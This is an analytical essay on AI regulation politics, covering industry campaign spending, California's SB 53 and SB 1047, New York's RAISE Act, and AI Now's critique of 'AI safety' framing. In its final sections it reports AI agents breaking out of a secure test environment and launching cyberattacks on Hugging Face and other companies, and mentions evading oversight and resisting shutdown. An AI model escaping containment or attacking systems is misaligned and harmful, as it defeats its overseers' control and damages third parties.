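Campaign money can influence politicians before anyone spends it. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said many elected officials took this to mean the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

The firm followed through in August 2025, when it helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group that began with more than $100 million from the firm and other backers, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both sides went on raising money after these early sums.

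The industry's campaign money did not get it the results it wanted. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November midterms and that pro-safety groups did well. It also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and many of the candidates the industry opposed would probably have won anyway. The midterms show that more than $100 million was not enough to overcome a strong national swing, but they do not show that campaign money is harmless to AI regulation. The industry was also split, since one leading AI company was funding the pro-safety side.

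### What happened to the laws that passed

California and New York have both passed laws on the most capable AI models, and both laws lost provisions on the way.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed a year earlier after many companies opposed it. Legislators also dropped a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030 before the final vote on SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. Most of the leading developers were already publishing safety plans by then, so the law mainly made a voluntary practice mandatory. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had predicted this kind of support, explaining that a large company may want its existing practices written into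 law because it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up.

New York's RAISE Act changed more. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Industry groups campaigned against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban on release, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the text close to California's. The final law still requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the amendments added a state office to oversee developers.

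This is better evidence than the Washington facial recognition law because New York's legislature had already passed a stricter version. Hochul had another reason to want changes, since matching California's rules spares companies from following two sets. But the industry also made that argument, and it does not explain why the fines had to fall by 90%.

People who want strong safety rules disagree about how much good the remaining provisions will do. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a survey of the companies' public positions written before either bill was signed, calls both bills too weak to make much difference. Its author nevertheless defers to trusted experts who thought the two would do substantial good.

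### Could the argument ever fail?

The critics point to lobbying when companies fight a bill, as with the RAISE Act, and call it co-optation when a company supports one, as Microsoft did in Washington. If both count as capture, neither opposing nor supporting a bill could prove the critics wrong.

Suspicion of companies is also a poor guide to which laws to support. *Reverse regulatory capture* describes how an industry can allege "regulatory capture" to defeat a rule, and Wei and colleagues doubt that some companies' accusations are sincere. There is also little evidence for the common claim that companies support regulation to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It adds that professions threatened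 by AI, such as lawyers and doctors, could also try to sway a regulator.

Judging a rule by its content, regardless of who supported it, avoids this problem. AI Now's own writings provide two criteria. The first is whether a rule shifts the burden of proof, so that a company must show its product is safe before selling it. The second is whether it limits what the company may do at all. A rule that meets either criterion counts against the forecast of weak regulation, even if every company in the industry endorsed it.

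By this test, the American record mostly supports the critics. SB 53 requires disclosure but lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. The RAISE Act had a real limit, but it was removed, and Colorado dropped requirements that had placed part of the burden on companies. Europe fits the critics' argument less well. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned some uses outright, such as social scoring and most emotion recognition at work. Its high-risk rules would shift the burden of proof by requiring companies to show that they comply before they sell a system, but the Omnibus postponed those rules.

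The test cannot show why a rule is weak, because a legislature may decide that a ban would do more harm than good. Comparing versions of a bill from before and after companies campaigned against it, as in New York, helps to identify the reason. The FRONTIER Act will soon allow another comparison. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. Democrats take control of the House in January. If Congress passes the bill with that floor intact over the industry's objections, the critics will have been wrong to predict a federal law that stops states from going further.

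## Why do they distrust calls for "AI safety" regulation, and what do they want instead?

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act deal mainly with severe risks from the most capable models. Whittaker and AI Now began to question that focus in the spring of 2023, when prominent researchers and executives started warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google that May to speak about the danger.

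### Four different complaints

Whittaker complained that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said it also distracts them from the few corporations that decide what AI does and whom it serves. Google had fired the researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 after she refused to withdraw a paper on AI's harms to marginalised groups. Hinton said Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own, and Whittaker replied that such harms are existential for the people who suffer them. Kak had made a similar point about the law a few weeks earlier. The AI Now Institute quotes her telling The Atlantic that "the thing that really scares these companies is regulation. Regulation today."

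Fear can also work as advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Kak and Myers West wrote in 2023 that excitement and anxiety about large models both reinforce the idea that these models are a scientific turning point. As an example of the anxiety, they cited an open letter from that March calling for a pause in training the largest models. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he calls extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

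Another complaint is that safety rules favour incumbents, because a government that thinks AI is dangerous may trust only a few large companies to build it. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) quotes Marc Andreessen's warning about a "cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors". Andreessen, whose venture capital firm later helped launch Leading the Future, shares AI Now's suspicion but almost none of its politics, since he wants companies to build AI as fast as they can.

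Myers West objected to the scope of the rules OpenAI called for, and the AI Now Institute quotes her on the company's "very, very delicate phrasing." OpenAI asked for rules on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) or on models above some threshold, and such rules would leave out everything it already sells.

### Safety research as an argument against binding rules

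*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) develops this suspicion into a theory. Yew and Judge write from within the field, as both have posts at a Berkeley centre for AI safety research. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 account of how developers designed file-sharing networks to get around copyright law. They argue that technology can reduce the burden of law on a company, either by putting its conduct outside an existing law or by helping it secure a milder law in future.

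Synthetic data, which a model generates, is an example of the former. A company can argue that privacy law does not apply to this data because it was never collected from anyone. Google made a related argument about the EU's draft AI Act, saying that prioritizing privacy-protecting technology would make it hard to prove compliance with the rules on training data or to give regulators direct access to datasets.

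Yew and Judge's main example of how companies influence future law is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Companies voluntarily promise to add safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level, and they describe the tests as rigorous enough to rely on. But when governments consider binding rules, the companies call the science of testing "nascent". OpenAI did so in 2023, and Amodei did so in 2024, giving it as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge also found a 2023 statement in which Anthropic assured customers that its safety policy would not alter current uses of its Claude models. This is good evidence for Myers West's complaint about scope.

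The two positions on testing are compatible, however, because a test can be good enough to justify caution and still too crude to write into a statute. Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to protect anyone, and they are right not to. Their list includes end-to-end encryption, which spares a company from handing over messages because it cannot read them. Signal uses this kind of encryption, and Whittaker defends it as a protection for users. The fact that a safety measure suits a company is therefore a reason to examine it, but does not prove that it is a trick.

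### The alternative programme

Kak and Myers West want companies to show that an AI system is fit for release before they release it, much as governments already require for medicines. They also draw on banking, where nobody can predict which decision by a large bank will cause the next crisis, so after several crises regulators came to expect banks to show that they were controlling their risks. Kak and Myers West would forbid some uses of AI whatever the company could show. They want bright-line rules for these uses, meaning flat prohibitions or requirements that leave little to a company's judgement.

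The programme also treats privacy law as a way to regulate AI. Sweden's data protection authority, for example, stopped a school from using facial recognition to take attendance because this was disproportionate. In a June 2023 interview with Context, Whittaker said that limits on data collection could deprive AI models of their raw material. The effect on each company would depend on the limit. A ban on using behavioural data for advertising would hurt Google and Meta badly, but it would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic less because they grew without an advertising business.

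Kak and Myers West want Congress to pass the antitrust bills that lapsed in January 2023 and regulators to block mergers that would give a company more data. They also have high hopes for workers, who can refuse to build something before any law forbids it. They want stronger protection for whistleblowers and limits on non-disparagement agreements, which stop former employees from criticising a company. Whittaker pointed to the Hollywood writers and actors who were demanding limits on generative AI in their workplaces. In 2025, Brennan and colleagues repeated the demands for bans, testing, data limits and antitrust enforcement.

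### Why audits should not come first

An algorithmic audit checks an automated system for error, bias or other harm, and is often done by a third party. Kak and Myers West accept that audits can be useful. Independent audits by journalists and researchers revealed many of the harms that led to campaigns against facial recognition and predictive policing. But Kak and Myers West object to making audits the main response to harmful AI.

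Their first reason is that nobody has agreed what an auditor should look for. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to undergo audits for "systemic risks" to fundamental rights. This leaves the auditor to decide what matters, and the consulting firm Deloitte has proposed using its own methods. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never take on Facebook because its harms were too diffuse. By contrast, Australia's competition regulator examined the travel site Trivago's algorithm to check whether the company had broken a specific law.

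Independence is another problem, because companies often pay their own auditors and outside researchers depend on companies for data. In 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. Auditors also assume that the system should exist, and check only how well it works.

For example, suppose a call centre buys emotion recognition software that judges from workers' faces and voices whether they are angry. An auditor finds that it wrongly labels 5 percent of calm white workers as angry, but 15 percent of calm Black workers. The seller collects more recordings of Black workers and retrains the software until the rate is 5 percent for everyone. The software passes its next audit, but the employer can still monitor its staff's moods and use the scores to decide whom to promote, and the seller now has more data than before.

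Under a ban, an inspector would need to establish only that the employer was using software to infer its workers' emotions, regardless of the software's error rates. Kak and Myers West think such software is pseudoscience, but they would ban it even if it worked perfectly, because they think an employer has no right to know how its workers feel. A ban can still lead to disputes about what it covers. Software that detects a lorry driver falling asleep also analyses a worker's face, and the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work makes an exception for medical and safety uses.

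Kak and Myers West also say that industry finds audits relatively uncontroversial. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that prescriptive regulation was "premature" and that the Chamber preferred voluntary frameworks. But voluntary audits are easy for companies to accept. Compulsory audits were dropped from SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act would rule out new ones at state level. A compulsory audit by an auditor the company does not choose may be a stronger measure than Kak and Myers West suggest.

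### Did the companies invent the danger?

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow development of more capable AI, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. Critics immediately voiced their old suspicions again. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

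Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research given higher priority. His other examples include Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun is the only one of the three who runs an AI company and the only one who says he is not worried.

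The exact percentages deserve little weight. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* reports a median of 5 percent in a 2023 survey, so the answers may depend heavily on how the question is worded. People who build AI also have no special skill at forecasting, and Whittaker would add that academics rely on companies for computing power. But even if the probabilities are wrong, the survey is still a reply to Ball, because it shows that the worry is common among people with no AI company to promote.

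Alexander also argues that the companies' leaders worried about AI before they had companies. A 62-page record from October 2013 shows Amodei debating the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) when he did not work in technology. In 2017, at OpenAI, he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI developers to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how to raise more money. Brockman later helped to fund Leading the Future, so in this case the person who warned about AI and the person who paid to fight its regulation disagreed from the start.

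Other people risked losing money to issue the same warning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares.

This evidence refutes the idea that companies made up the danger to sell their products. The warnings may still work as advertising, since a sincere warning can also impress customers. And Amodei's opinion in 2013 does not settle how he will act now that he has investors.

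California's legislature took the warnings seriously in SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, submit to yearly outside audits and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open-source models, according to Yew and Judge. Anthropic criticised the early versions, obtained changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. One of those changes prevented the state from suing over poor safety practices unless harm had occurred or was imminent.

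Most large companies did not back the bill, which suggests they were not seeking safety laws as a barrier to competitors. They also did not treat the bill as a harmless distraction from stricter rules. But Kak could fairly cite the episode as support, because several companies that had warned of catastrophe resisted a binding law meant to prevent it.

A rule can help incumbents even if its supporters didn't intend it to. Privacy campaigners sincerely wanted to restrict third-party cookies, the small files that let outside companies track people across websites. Google could do without them because it collects so much data through its own services, and publishers complained that its plan would increase its dominance in advertising. Britain's competition authority investigated and made Google offer commitments. Safety rules can work in the same way, since a large company can spread the cost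 of compliance over more revenue. SB 1047's threshold would have spared most startups this cost. A general slowdown has no such protection for startups, and it could preserve the lead of whichever companies were ahead when it began.

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is about public attention, so the companies' sincerity can't settle it. Neither Whittaker nor Kak measures the effect. The events of 2026 count against the strong version of the complaint, that such talk prevents action on present harms. Talk of extinction was widespread that autumn, yet in the same year Meta reached a settlement over harm to children and Europe banned apps that make fake nude images. Legislators can evidently deal with both kinds of harm, though they might have done more about present ones if they had heard less about extinction.

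Alexander's evidence has little bearing on the complaint about scope, which concerns the wording of proposals and was the most accurate of the four complaints in 2023. Even SB 1047 faced a version of this complaint when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Since then, the most advanced models have become the main products of OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 53 applies to these models, so a threshold that once excluded everything on sale may now cover a company's best-selling model.

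### What progress in AI has changed

Some of the critics' early arguments depended on AI being unimpressive. Kak and Myers West wrote that the technology often "doesn't work as claimed" and that large models frequently failed to give meaningful answers. Whittaker told Fast Company that the danger Hinton described was "largely kind of made up", that there was no evidence these models were conscious, and that people could always unplug the servers.

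Much of this is now out of date. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists what the companies disclosed that summer. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had worked together over several months to break out of a secure test environment, and had then launched a sustained cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. Google announced in September that its Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May. The systems didn't need to be conscious to do any of this, and unplugging a server is a good safeguard only if someone notices a reason to do it in time.

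Loss of control now belongs among the present harms Whittaker wanted people to talk about, though extinction is still a forecast. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report, published early that year, judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. But the report came out before the summer's disclosures, and OpenAI's agents showed some of these abilities on a smaller scale.

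AI Now's staff have partly adjusted their argument, as the institute's summaries of several interviews from that autumn show. Boyan Milanov, a research scientist there, blamed AI's rogue behaviour on companies that had not followed standard cybersecurity practice. In October, Brennan steered a New York Times discussion away from abstract risk and towards the harms caused by companies "willing to gamble with our lives and our economy". In November, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, distinguished real safety concerns from extinction claims, which she considers unsubstantiated, and recommended established methods of risk assessment. An argument about negligence does not depend on AI being weak, and it becomes more serious as AI becomes more capable.

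The complaints about concentrated power and self-serving proposals do not depend on what AI can do, and neither does the objection that an employer has no right to know its workers' feelings. The claim that emotion recognition is pseudoscience does, but a better model would not necessarily refute it, because a face may not reveal what a person feels.

### Where the camps agree

Despite their disagreements, the critics and the safety advocates outside the companies both distrust companies' promises and want to protect employees who speak out. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign a non-disparagement agreement illustrates why Kak and Myers West wanted limits on such agreements. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter in July asking the government for tools to slow AI down if necessary. The letter is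 an example of collective action by technology workers, which Whittaker practised at Google and has recommended since, though she has doubted the cause it supports.

Some safety advocates disagree with the AI companies. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement with China. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

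Both camps also like the idea of requiring companies to prove a system safe before releasing it, but that is hard to do. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that a model's performance on safety tests does not indicate how it will behave in use, so such tests cannot do for AI what crash tests do for cars.

 

If that is right, the critics and the companies draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. Amodei said in 2024 that the science of testing was too immature for prescriptive laws, while AI Now's principle implies that it is too immature for the products. A regulator can manage the problem for software with a single task, such as sorting job applications, by defining what the software must do and checking that it does it. But a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. Unless someone decides what counts as proof, the requirement could become a ban on such models or a formality like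 the audits that Kak and Myers West criticise.

A test before release would also come too late for some of the dangers that worry safety advocates. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and then attacked Hugging Face, and a rule about what companies may release does not cover testing.
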